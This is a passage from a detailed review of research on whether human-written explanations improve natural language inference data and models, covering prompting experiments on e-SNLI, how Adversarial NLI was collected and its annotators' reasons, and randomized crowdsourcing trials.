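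Results also differed widely between models. Each did best with a different source of explanations, except Mistral, which did best with none. Only Llama 70B's gain of 7.2 points from human explanations is convincing, because its accuracy varied by less than two points between runs. Mistral's loss of 7.0 points is much less certain, because its accuracy with human explanations had a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The solved examples mattered far more than any explanation, and without them the models averaged 59.3%.

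### Better results with other examples

Human explanations reached about 76% when Dhaini and colleagues chose the prompt examples differently. They scored the model's own explanations on two automatic tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its answer, and filled the prompts with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pairs. The ranking did not use the human explanations, so for prompts containing them, only the choice of pairs changed.

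Changing the pairs in a prompt can raise accuracy even without explanations, so a fair comparison needs a baseline with the same six pairs and no explanations. Dhaini and colleagues ran this baseline for the most faithful selections but not for the least faithful ones.

| How they chose the examples | No explanations | Human | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
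| Most faithful, first test | 73.7% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| Most faithful, second test | 74.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 70.1% |
| Least faithful, first test | – | 75.6% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| Least faithful, second test | – | 76.3% | 67.5% | 72.9% | 69.6% |

In the three comparisons with a baseline, human explanations changed accuracy by +0.2, +2.5 and −0.8 points, an average gain of 0.6. The highest accuracy, 76.3%, has no baseline, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to it. New pairs without explanations had already raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

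The 75.6% may also be the result of a copying error. In that setting, three of the four models have the same accuracy, to a tenth of a point, with human explanations as with GPT-4o-mini's, and the same coincidence occurs in the results for commonsense questions.

Human explanations ranked first among the four sources in every row, but model-written explanations lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons that have a baseline. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, possibly because the explaining models received different instructions. He and colleagues let ChatGPT name the label. Dhaini and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini not to hint at it, while nearly all of e-SNLI's human explanations reveal it.

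That instruction has odd effects on neutral pairs. One of GPT-4o-mini's sentences for e-SNLI is "The girl's smile suggests that she likely has straight teeth". If the pair is neutral, as it seems to be, the sentence supports the wrong label. A model shown this sentence beside the label "neutral" learns little about why the pair is neutral, and may learn to ignore explanations. A fair comparison of human and model-written explanations would let both reveal the label equally often.

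Another drawback of using only pairs that a model got wrong is that some count as wrong only because of a doubtful label. In one pair from the study, the premise is "A man dressed for cooler weather blows leaves" and the garbled hypothesis is "A man for cooler weather". The label is neutral, but the human explanation is that the two descriptions mean the same, which supports entailment. Such a mismatch can help researchers find wrong labels, but it makes the pair a poor example for a prompt.

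The other datasets with model-written explanations show larger gains. o3-mini's explanations raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4% on a test of recognizing sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% on true-or-false logical expressions. Much of this gain probably comes from writing any text at all before answering. Without examples, an instruction to think step by step gave 75.2% and 80.6% on these tasks. On e-SNLI, the same instruction made almost no difference, with an average of 59.1% with it and 59.3% without it.

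### Explanations for the wrong pair

To test whether an explanation's content matters, Dhaini and colleagues kept the six pairs from the first most-faithful setting and gave each a random explanation from elsewhere in the dataset. With human explanations on e-SNLI, accuracy fell 10.6 points, from 76.2% to about 65.6%. That is eight points lower than with no explanations, so the explanations did affect the models' predictions.

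However, the harm from wrong explanations does not show that correct ones help, and on the same pairs the correct explanations had added only 2.5 points. Dhaini and colleagues also apparently drew the swapped explanations without regard to the label, a flaw shared with the earlier fine-tuning experiments. A model could lose ten points just from seeing "cannot" in explanations for entailment pairs.

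Two other results fit this account. Explanations of commonsense questions have no standard wording for each answer, and swapping the human-written ones changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. In e-SNLI prompts, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of commonsense questions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, while its explanations of other e-SNLI pairs lowered it by 16.2 points. If only relevance mattered, explanations from a different task should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

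He and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was less accurate with mismatched explanations, whether human or model-written, than with none. They too report no control for the label, although the same-label swap that Ludan and colleagues used in fine-tuning would be easy to do in a prompt.

### Models that already reason

Newer models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt contains no examples with explanations. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, measured how much such examples still help GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o wrote the explanations itself after seeing one sample explanation for each label. Each prompt had eight solved examples. The table gives accuracy on the three parts of Adversarial NLI.

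| Prompt | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with labels only | 70.67% | 61.05% | 61.58% |
| Examples with one explanation each | 75.58% | 63.87% | 65.07% |
| Labels only, then "Let's think step by step" | 74.90% | 65.55% | 65.99% |
| Examples with an explanation for every label | 77.40% | 67.61% | 67.70% |

Including explanations in the prompt raised accuracy by about four points on average, but asking the model to think step by step, without any explanations in the prompt, raised it by about as much. The gain therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering rather than from the explanations in the examples. Dhaini and colleagues could not separate these two possible sources on e-SNLI because they tried step-by-step thinking only in prompts without examples.

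The method in the last row uses the same idea as Kumar and Talukdar's NILE. Each example contains an argument for each of the three labels, followed by the correct label, and the model writes the same for the new pair. This added about two more points. When Honda and Oka only told GPT-4o to consider why each label could be correct, it often gave a general explanation instead, and its score didn't improve. Explained examples can thus teach a model a procedure that it doesn't follow when only given an instruction.

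The procedure can also lower scores. On SNLI itself, Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 90.00% with one explanation per example and 80.45% with three.

Honda and Oka also tested a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One explanation per example raised its accuracy from 59.55% to 63.20% on SNLI and by 0.7 to 5.0 points on the parts of Adversarial NLI. But a model that gets only 60% of SNLI right can gain far more from examples than a strong one. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples seldom improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly show them the expected answer format. If NLI is similar, explained examples will add little to the accuracy of today's best models, whether people or models write the explanations.

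Human explanations might still give a model information that better reasoning can't supply. In one of Honda and Oka's examples, GPT-4o concluded that a film was not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, which was wrong according to the dataset's label. In another, it used facts about a film director that were not in the premise. The annotators' conventions determine how much outside knowledge a reader may use and how probable a hypothesis must be before it "follows". A few of the annotators' explanations could show a model these conventions. Honda and Oka did not test this, because their prompts contained only GPT-4o's explanations.

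## Adversarial NLI: annotators' reasons for a model's mistakes

Adversarial NLI asked annotators to make a model fail and then explain why it had failed. Unlike the e-SNLI annotators, who explained labels without knowing how a model would answer, they knew the model's answer. Yet most of their reasons explain the label rather than the model's mistake.

### Writing pairs until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected the pairs on Mechanical Turk in five steps:

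1. A writer receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis to fit that label. A model labels the pair at once, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds.
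4. If the model chooses a different label, the writer explains why they think it went wrong.
5. Two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new pairs and had annotators try to fool it in the next round. The first model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second was a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's pairs and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The third was another group, with the second round's pairs added to its training data.

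| Round | Model attacked | Source of premises | Training pairs | Development and test pairs | Model errors | Verified model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 each | 29.68% | 18.33% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 each | 16.59% | 8.07% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 100,459 | 1,200 each | 17.47% | 8.60% |
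| All | | | 162,865 | 3,200 each | 18.54% | 9.52% |

The verified error rate fell by more than half after the first round, partly because RoBERTa is a better model than BERT. It rose slightly in the third round because of the new sources, but on Wikipedia passages alone it kept falling, to 6.92%.

Verifiers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors in the first round and only about half in later rounds, as a comparison of the last two columns shows. The unconfirmed pairs had wrong or disputable labels, so the data would have been much noisier without verification.

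The development and test sets contain only verified errors. On these, the annotators agreed about as well as SNLI's did, by a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The comparison is biased in favor of Adversarial NLI because verification had already removed the pairs that people rejected.

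The training set is less clean. Most of its pairs are ones the model got right, which nobody verified and for which the writers gave no reason. It also includes pairs on which the verifiers overruled the writer. Any reason the writer gave for one of those pairs would support the writer's original label, not the one now in the dataset.

### Two claims in one reason

One premise from the first round is a short biography of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, that ends with his assassination. The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". The writer's target label was entailment, and both verifiers agreed, but BERT predicted neutral.

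The writer makes two claims in the reason. The first is that an assassinated man must have had an assassin, so another person "laid waste to him". This explains the label, and anyone can check it by reading the pair. The second is that the system probably didn't recognize the phrase "laid waste". This is a guess about how the model processed the text, since the writer saw only three probabilities.

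The guess may be right, but BERT could also have had trouble with "another individual", or with linking the assassination at the end of a long sentence to the name at the start of the passage. Replacing "laid waste to" with "killed" would test this. If BERT still predicted neutral, the phrase would not be the main problem.

The procedure did not ask writers to run such tests, although their repeated attempts may sometimes have worked like one. In the second and third rounds, that evidence was unreliable because Nie and colleagues picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for every attempt, to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. A writer who changed one word and saw the probabilities move could not tell whether the new word or a different model had caused the change.

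Most writers apparently didn't try to explain why the model was wrong. Nie and colleagues print twelve pairs with their reasons, and only three of the reasons mention the system. Williams and colleagues, in the expert analysis described earlier, counted the words in the reasons for all 3,200 development pairs. They found "system" 753 times, so at least three-quarters of the reasons don't contain the word, though some of those may refer to the model in another way.

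A reason can also be wrong about the model but still help explain the label. In a story from the third round, Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable giving. The hypothesis that he gave some of it is labeled a contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. According to the writer, Greg gave all of the information and not some, and the system couldn't tell the two words apart. But in logic "all" implies "some", so the model's answer is at least defensible. The reason does show that the writer took "some" to mean "not all", as people often do in conversation.

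Another premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the label is entailment. The label depends on the year being 2019, which the writer states in the reason. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date should now reject the hypothesis, but the benchmark will count that answer as wrong.

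Williams and colleagues mostly counted words when they analyzed the reasons. They found many verbs such as "think" and "know", which could mean that writers imagined the system had a mind. They also found many words such as "probably" and "may", which could mean that writers knew they were guessing. But both kinds of word are just as natural in an explanation of a neutral label. For example, one writer explains that a man's brother is a novelist but that "we do not know if the brother is also a politician". Someone would have to read the reasons and sort their claims to find out how often, and how confidently, writers diagnosed the model.

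### Which inferences fooled the models

Williams and colleagues' main contribution is a set of about 40 tags for the kinds of inference that a pair requires. Their expert, a linguist with ten years' experience, applied a tag only if the feature helped to determine the label. The mere presence of a number in the premise, for example, was not enough. The tags fall into these broad types:

- Numerical inferences involve quantities, dates, ages or counting.
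- Basic inferences involve word meanings, negation, comparison, idioms, or cause and effect.
- Reference inferences require knowing whom or what a name or pronoun stands for.
- Tricky inferences involve changes in word order, implied meanings or wordplay.
- Reasoning inferences require outside facts or a judgement of what is plausible.

The table gives the share of development pairs with each type. A pair can have several types, and the expert used between five and six tags per pair on average. The last row counts labels the expert disagreed with.

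| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Label error | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The share of numerical pairs fell sharply in the third round because that round added sources that contain fewer numbers than Wikipedia. Across the dataset, 39.7% of the pairs with Wikipedia premises are numerical, compared with only 3.5% of the fiction pairs. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia and had rates of 40.8% and 38.5%, so the rate among the third round's Wikipedia pairs must also have been about 40%. The small drop in the second round may have occurred because the model had learned to handle numbers better. Williams and colleagues expect writers to have less success with numbers against a model trained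 on the previous round's numerical pairs.

Williams and colleagues measured how hard each type was by the average probability that each model gave to the correct label. They conclude that reference was the hardest type overall, followed by tricky and reasoning inferences. Guessing would give an average of 0.33, and the RoBERTa model from the third round averaged 0.41 on reference pairs, 0.44 on basic pairs, 0.45 on tricky and reasoning pairs, and 0.52 on numerical pairs.

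These differences are small, and the order changes from round to round. On the first round's pairs, the same model did worst on tricky inferences, scoring 0.65 against 0.70 to 0.73 for the other types. On the third round's pairs, which writers had chosen because this group of models failed on them, it did worst on numerical inferences, scoring 0.20. Its overall result on numerical pairs is good in large part because most of them come from the first two rounds, and it had already been trained on data from those rounds.

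Finer tags within the reasoning pairs show that the model had the least trouble with situations that are simply likely and the most with debatable opinions, such as whether a film is humorous. Among numerical pairs, models did worst when they had to count things mentioned in the text.

A second expert independently tagged 200 of the pairs. The paper reports average agreement of 92% on the broad types and 75% on the finer tags, but its appendix suggests these figures are swapped. There, agreement on the broad types averages about 73%, and most of the finer tags are above 90%. The finer tags score high mainly because most are rare, and two people who hardly ever use a tag will nearly always agree that it doesn't apply.

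Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators after correcting for chance, was 0.68 for numerical inferences, 0.45 for basic ones and about 0.26 for both reference and tricky ones. It was only 0.16 for reasoning, the most common type. The numerical results are therefore fairly dependable, while claims about reasoning depend heavily on one person's judgement.

### Whether the expert used the reasons

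Tagging the pairs was slow work, and the writers had already given a reason for each one. Williams and colleagues don't report that the expert relied on these reasons, though it would be good evidence for collecting them if the expert had. They describe the tags as a judgement about what in the premise or hypothesis could determine the label, and the instructions they describe for the second expert don't mention the reasons.

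The main expert may well have read the writers' reasons. The paper prints reasons beside the pairs, and one example in the tagging guide, "It says 'mostly positive' so it stands to reason some were negative", sounds like a writer's reason. But the expert's tagging may not have depended on them, so the error analysis doesn't show that the reasons were useful.

The writers' reasons could probably have saved the expert some of the tagging work. For the pair about the assassinated editor, the expert tagged an idiom that the writer had also pointed out. Another pair has a news report about a biker who hit a lamppost and the hypothesis that the lamppost was stationary. The writer explains that lampposts don't usually move, and the expert tagged the pair as requiring an outside fact. An experiment could test whether reasons help by giving two groups of experts the same pairs, one group with reasons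 and one without, and comparing their speed and agreement.

### What made the pairs hard

Adversarial NLI is difficult because Nie and colleagues included in the test set only pairs that the model got wrong. A pair is excluded if a shortcut leads the model to the correct label, so the remaining pairs are those on which the patterns it has learned lead it to the wrong one.

Nie and colleagues measured the remaining shortcuts by training RoBERTa on all their data, once with premises and once without:

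| Test set | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% |
| Round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| Round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% |

A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, so the shortcuts from those datasets no longer worked. But the scores of 43 to 50% in the table are well above chance, which means the writers introduced new shortcuts. In the last two rounds, the premise added less than three points to RoBERTa's accuracy, partly because writers had selected the test pairs for fooling RoBERTa. XLNet, a different model trained on the same data, did somewhat better, scoring 50.7% and 48.3%.

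Nie and colleagues also tested the adversarial pairs as training data, substituting them for an equal number of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. Accuracy on the adversarial development pairs rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for the first round, from 26.1% to 42.9% for the second and from 27.1% to 42.0% for the third. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed.

Adding the adversarial pairs raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Scores on a test of antonyms rose by four to five points. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the areas that benefited, but RoBERTa's scores rose by at most 0.3 points on negation and fell by about half a point on word overlap.

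None of these experiments used the reasons, so the gains came from the pairs alone. Having to give reasons could still have improved the pairs by making writers think harder. But writers gave a reason only after a hypothesis had fooled the model, so the requirement could affect only what they did next. Every writer had to give reasons, so there was no comparison group. The next section covers a later randomized trial that included one.

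### Training and prompting with the reasons

Kavumba and colleagues did use the annotators' reasons. They fine-tuned models on the mixture of e-SNLI and Adversarial NLI described earlier, although their paper's title includes the word "prompting". The table shows accuracy on Adversarial NLI without and then with explanations.

| Model | Parameters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
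| T5-small | 60 million | 46.5 → 52.5% | 37.6 → 56.4% | 40.4 → 59.1% |
| BART-base | 125 million | 56.8 → 53.0% | 41.5 → 50.3% | 40.9 → 54.0% |
| BART-large | 400 million | 64.9 → 65.9% | 44.4 → 57.1% | 46.5 → 59.6% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 66.1 → 77.2% | 49.2 → 67.8% | 49.4 → 68.0% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 74.9 → 81.8% | 58.9 → 72.5% | 57.9 → 74.8% |
| T0 | 11 billion | 69.6 → 75.6% | 53.7 → 60.6% | 55.0 → 59.9% |

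Taken at face value, these are the largest gains from human explanations in any of the fine-tuning studies on natural NLI data, averaging about 13 points in the second round and 14 in the third. But with explanations, T5-small beat the label-only version of T5-3B in the third round, which is hard to believe because T5-3B is 50 times as large.

The wording of the training inputs suggests another explanation. Many Adversarial NLI pairs have no reason, so Kavumba and colleagues began the input with "Is this true and why?" for pairs that had one and "Is this true?" for the rest. Since writers gave reasons only when they had fooled a model, the words "and why" also marked the pairs on which a model had failed.

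A hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words usually suggests entailment. If the input also reveals that the pair fooled a model, entailment becomes less likely, because the fooled model probably answered entailment. A model could learn to rely on word overlap and similar cues when "and why" is absent from the input, and to discount them when it is present. Every test pair had fooled a model, so if the test inputs contained "and why", discounting these cues would raise the score even if the content of the reasons didn't help.

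This can't explain every gain, since accuracy on SNLI also rose and every e-SNLI pair has an explanation. But it could explain much of the gain on Adversarial NLI. The obvious control would keep the two wordings and remove the reasons. Kavumba and colleagues varied the content of explanations, but only on e-SNLI. Until someone runs this control, their results are weak evidence that the reasons themselves help.

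The prompting experiments by He and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare prompts that contain the same kind of solved examples, with and without explanations. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Model | No explanations | Writers' reasons | ChatGPT's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.8% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 47.1% | 49.4% | 52.1% |
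| Vicuna 30B | 50.0% | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Average | 49.4% | 50.1% | 55.1% |

The writers' reasons helped three models and hurt two, for an average gain of less than one point. ChatGPT's explanations, which it wrote after seeing a few human ones, helped all five. The writers' reasons may have helped less because they were explaining a system's mistakes. A remark that the system didn't recognize a phrase doesn't show another model how to label a new pair. Researchers could test this by deleting the remarks about the system and keeping the rest of each reason.

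Another of He and colleagues' experiments suggests that the explained examples don't have to come from Adversarial NLI. On the first round, GPT-3.5 scored 52.6% when given solved examples from e-SNLI, whose caption pairs are easier, and 62.4% when given Adversarial NLI examples, both without explanations. With ChatGPT's explanations added to the e-SNLI examples, it scored 65.0%, slightly better than with the unexplained Adversarial NLI examples. The explained e-SNLI examples also led to a slightly higher score on the second round, 53.2% against 51.7%.

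### Scores since 2019

The third round is the hardest, and most later studies report it separately. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on it in 2019, and the original GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020. In November 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that none of the six models they tested, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, scored above 70%. GPT-4o scored about 68% with the best of Honda and Oka's prompts.

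These figures come from an earlier generation of models. Madaan and colleagues also tested only base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They took each model's answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the models could not reason in writing first. Their 70% is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

Developers rarely report how their models perform on NLI. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the reports accompanying major language models, only GPT-3's included an NLI benchmark, and it covered just one part of Adversarial NLI. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 other widely used and newer tests of language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were near the top of the observed range and statistically indistinguishable. Older benchmarks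 were more likely to be saturated, so Adversarial NLI, which dates from 2019, may well have little room left to show improvement.

A perfect score is probably impossible for any model and isn't a sensible goal. Williams and colleagues' main expert disagreed with about 3% of the labels and found roughly another 3% ambiguous. The two experts didn't agree on which labels were wrong; their kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. As models approach the limit set by these labels, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be pairs like the ones about Greg's survey and *Toolbox Murders*. A researcher can read the writer's reason for such a pair to see what the writer assumed before deciding whether the model was wrong.

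## A randomized trial of asking example writers to explain themselves

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to write examples with or without explanations, which gave their trial the comparison group that Adversarial NLI lacked. They had some reason to expect a benefit, because people in an earlier experiment wrote better product reviews when they had to assess their own work. But the trial used multiple-choice question answering, not NLI, so only some of its results are likely to carry over.

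### Four ways to collect questions

Each worker read a passage from one of ten genres, chosen on the model of MultiNLI, and wrote two questions about it with four answer choices each. The instructions asked for one correct answer and for wrong answers that would tempt a careless reader. There were four protocols:

- **Baseline:** Workers only wrote questions.
- **Justification:** For each question, workers also wrote one to three sentences on the reasoning behind the correct answer and on what made the question hard.
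- **Expert:** Workers took a tutorial, and the best 60% went on to three small practice rounds. After each round, three researchers graded the questions, sent feedback and kept the top 80% of the workers.
- **Crowd:** Workers went through the same steps, but after the first practice round the best 20% of them took over the grading from the researchers.

Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, about 30 reached the final round, and the results include only questions from that round. Nangia and colleagues don't report how many people wrote for Baseline or Justification.

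Workers spent 12 to 15 minutes writing two questions and earned $3.50, or $4 with justifications. Each justification therefore earned them 25 cents, regardless of its quality.

Other workers then answered questions from all four protocols, mixed together. Nangia and colleagues discarded any question that had no majority answer or that most people called invalid. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to kappa.

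| Protocol | Questions written | Questions kept | Cost per question | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | 1,492 | $1.75 | 0.81 |
| Justification | 1,534 | 1,437 | $2.00 | 0.77 |
| Crowd | 1,600 | 1,544 | $5.00 | 0.71 |
| Expert | 1,580 | 1,500 | $3.76 | 0.67 |

6.3% of the Justification questions failed this check, compared with 4.2% of the Baseline questions. A few careless writers could account for the difference, but there is no sign here that explaining their questions made writers more careful or the data cleaner.

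### Training made questions harder and explanations did not

Models can do badly on a question because it is hard or because it is unclear. To separate the two, Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 500 questions per protocol. They used some of the answers as votes on which choice was correct and the rest to estimate human accuracy. Their main comparison covers only the questions on which the votes were unanimous.

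They tested RoBERTa fine-tuned on RACE, an existing set of multiple-choice questions, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on 15 question-answering datasets. Neither model had trained on the new questions. The gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy, in percentage points.

| Protocol | Unanimous questions | Human accuracy | RoBERTa | Gap | UnifiedQA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 340 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | 96.2% | 2.9 |
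| Justification | 307 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | 95.8% | 2.9 |
| Crowd | 277 | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | 97.1% | 1.4 |
| Expert | 271 | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | 92.5% | 6.7 |

The Expert gap was about twice the Baseline gap for both models, while the Justification gap was no larger than Baseline's for either. With around 300 questions per protocol, a difference of two points could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore still have a small benefit, but one as large as Expert's is very unlikely.

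On the full datasets, RoBERTa scored lower on Justification (86.5%) than on Baseline (88.8%). This difference disappeared on the unanimous questions, so it may come from unclear questions rather than hard ones.

The Expert protocol combined training, feedback and selection, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. Expert grading probably mattered, because the experts' grades agreed with one another much more than the crowdworkers' did (α of 0.65 against 0.33). The Crowd questions also became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, the only stage at which experts graded them.

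Expert costs more than Justification for a small dataset but could cost less for a large one. Once workers are trained, Expert costs $1.75 per question, the same as Baseline, while each justification adds 25 cents. Counting the experts' time, Expert would become cheaper at roughly 16,000 questions if the same writers kept working.

### Fewer shortcuts, perhaps

The trial also included a counterpart to the hypothesis-only model. Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on incomplete questions, where guessing would score 25%.

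| Protocol | Passage and answers | Question and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 41.9% | 34.9% |
| Justification | 57.9% | 38.3% | 33.9% |
| Crowd | 57.7% | 43.9% | 35.2% |
| Expert | 52.0% | 42.8% | 35.7% |

When the model wasn't shown the question, it scored 12 points lower on Justification than on Baseline. A model can do well on this test when only one answer fits the passage, so the lower score could mean that the wrong answers in Justification were more plausible. Perhaps having to say what made a question hard led some writers to improve their wrong answers.

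A second result favours explanations. When Nangia and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two other question datasets instead of RACE, it scored 8 and 12 points lower on Justification than on Baseline. They didn't repeat either comparison on the unanimous questions alone, so unclear questions may again explain part of the difference. These results justify repeating the trial, but they don't outweigh the main comparison.

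The explanations were often poor. In a random sample of 100, about 48% were copies or near-copies of other explanations, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were generally much better, and some explained why the wrong answers were tempting.

The trial therefore measured the effect of asking for explanations. If half the workers paste in a stock sentence, that effect is smaller than the effect of writing good explanations. Nangia and colleagues accept that explanations might work better if researchers screened out such workers.

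### How far the result applies to NLI

The copying would probably also happen in NLI, because it comes from paying anonymous workers per item without checking what they write. The e-SNLI workers also used templates, even though software checked their explanations.

Explanations may have improved the wrong answers, but this has no close counterpart in NLI, where writers produce only a hypothesis for an assigned label. Writers can also easily explain the usual shortcuts. For example, someone asked to contradict a caption about a man running can write that he is sleeping, then explain that nobody sleeps and runs at once. Writing that explanation gives them no reason to look for a less obvious hypothesis. If explanations didn't make questions harder, they seem even less likely to make NLI pairs harder.

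Explanations might help the labels more. Nangia and colleagues chose question answering partly because the correct answer only has to be the best of four, whereas two NLI labels can both be defensible. A writer who had to explain why a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music might notice that the headphones could be silent. The trial offers little evidence on this because such doubts matter less in multiple-choice question answering.

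### Linguists who changed the instructions

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, ran their experiment on NLI but collected no explanations. They divided workers of similar initial skill into three groups, which wrote hypotheses for premises from the magazine *Slate*. Each group wrote about 3,500 pairs a week for five weeks. Four other people labelled 500 of each week's pairs. These became test data, and the rest became training data.

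One group worked without linguists. For the other two, linguists looked for shortcuts after each round and changed the instructions. They banned words that predicted a label, such as "never" in contradictions. They also paid 5 to 10 cents extra for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise. One of these two groups could talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

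For a premise about tough times for reviewers, a worker in the group without linguists wrote "Reviewers are going through difficult times", while a worker in the chatroom group wrote "Reviewers have seen better days", an idiom the reader has to know.

The table combines the published results with accuracies from an earlier version of the paper, in which Parrish and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI. The costs include the linguists' time at $40 an hour.

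| | No linguists | Linguists | Linguists and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 37 | 30 | 32 |
| Agreement (α) | 0.709 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| Pairs that passed validation | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Model accuracy, first round | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Model accuracy, all five rounds | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Cost per pair | $0.38 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

The groups already differed in the first round, before the linguists had changed anything, so the final accuracies alone are misleading. Over the five rounds, accuracy rose by three points on the data written without linguists, stayed the same with linguists, and fell by two points with linguists and a chatroom. The linguists' changes made the test data harder. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason, since these pairs had passed validation.

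The changes also slowed the growth of shortcuts. A hypothesis-only model improved in all three groups as the training data accumulated, but it improved less in the groups with linguists. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.049), and the model stayed above chance in every group.

Training on the harder data had no general benefit. RoBERTa models trained on the three datasets did about equally well on unfamiliar MultiNLI genres and on Adversarial NLI. The linguists' data did improve accuracy on two of the three kinds of HANS pairs, both involving the word overlap that some of the challenges targeted. The improvement was statistically significant only for a model that had already trained on MultiNLI, and in the earlier version of the paper that model got worse on the third kind.

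### Harder test data and more useful training data

Collecting only difficult examples can improve a test set but make a training set worse. Questions that every model gets right add little to a test set because they don't reveal differences between models. But training data has to cover what a model will need later, including the ordinary cases.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) showed this in a larger randomized study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Some of their workers wrote ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages, while others earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. Natural Questions is an existing dataset of real search queries.

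| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: ordinary questions | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |
| Attempts to fool BERT, chosen at random | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Only attempts that succeeded | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |

Training on successful attempts raised accuracy on adversarial questions by about six points but lowered it by almost ten on Natural Questions. Training on random attempts produced most of the gain with little loss on Natural Questions, so the loss came mainly from discarding the questions that BERT could answer. Adversarial NLI kept pairs that models classified correctly in its training set, which may be one reason training on it hardly affected accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. On 12 other question-answering datasets, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data usually gave worse results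 than training on ordinary data.

Other attempts to improve NLI writing have had similar results. *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation* (Suhr, Vania and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with longer premises, editing existing text instead of writing from scratch, and writing hypotheses that fit one premise but not another. The new methods reduced shortcuts, but models trained on the resulting data did worse on other datasets than models trained on ordinary MultiNLI-style pairs. Suhr and colleagues aren't sure why, though they suspect the writers' creativity matters.

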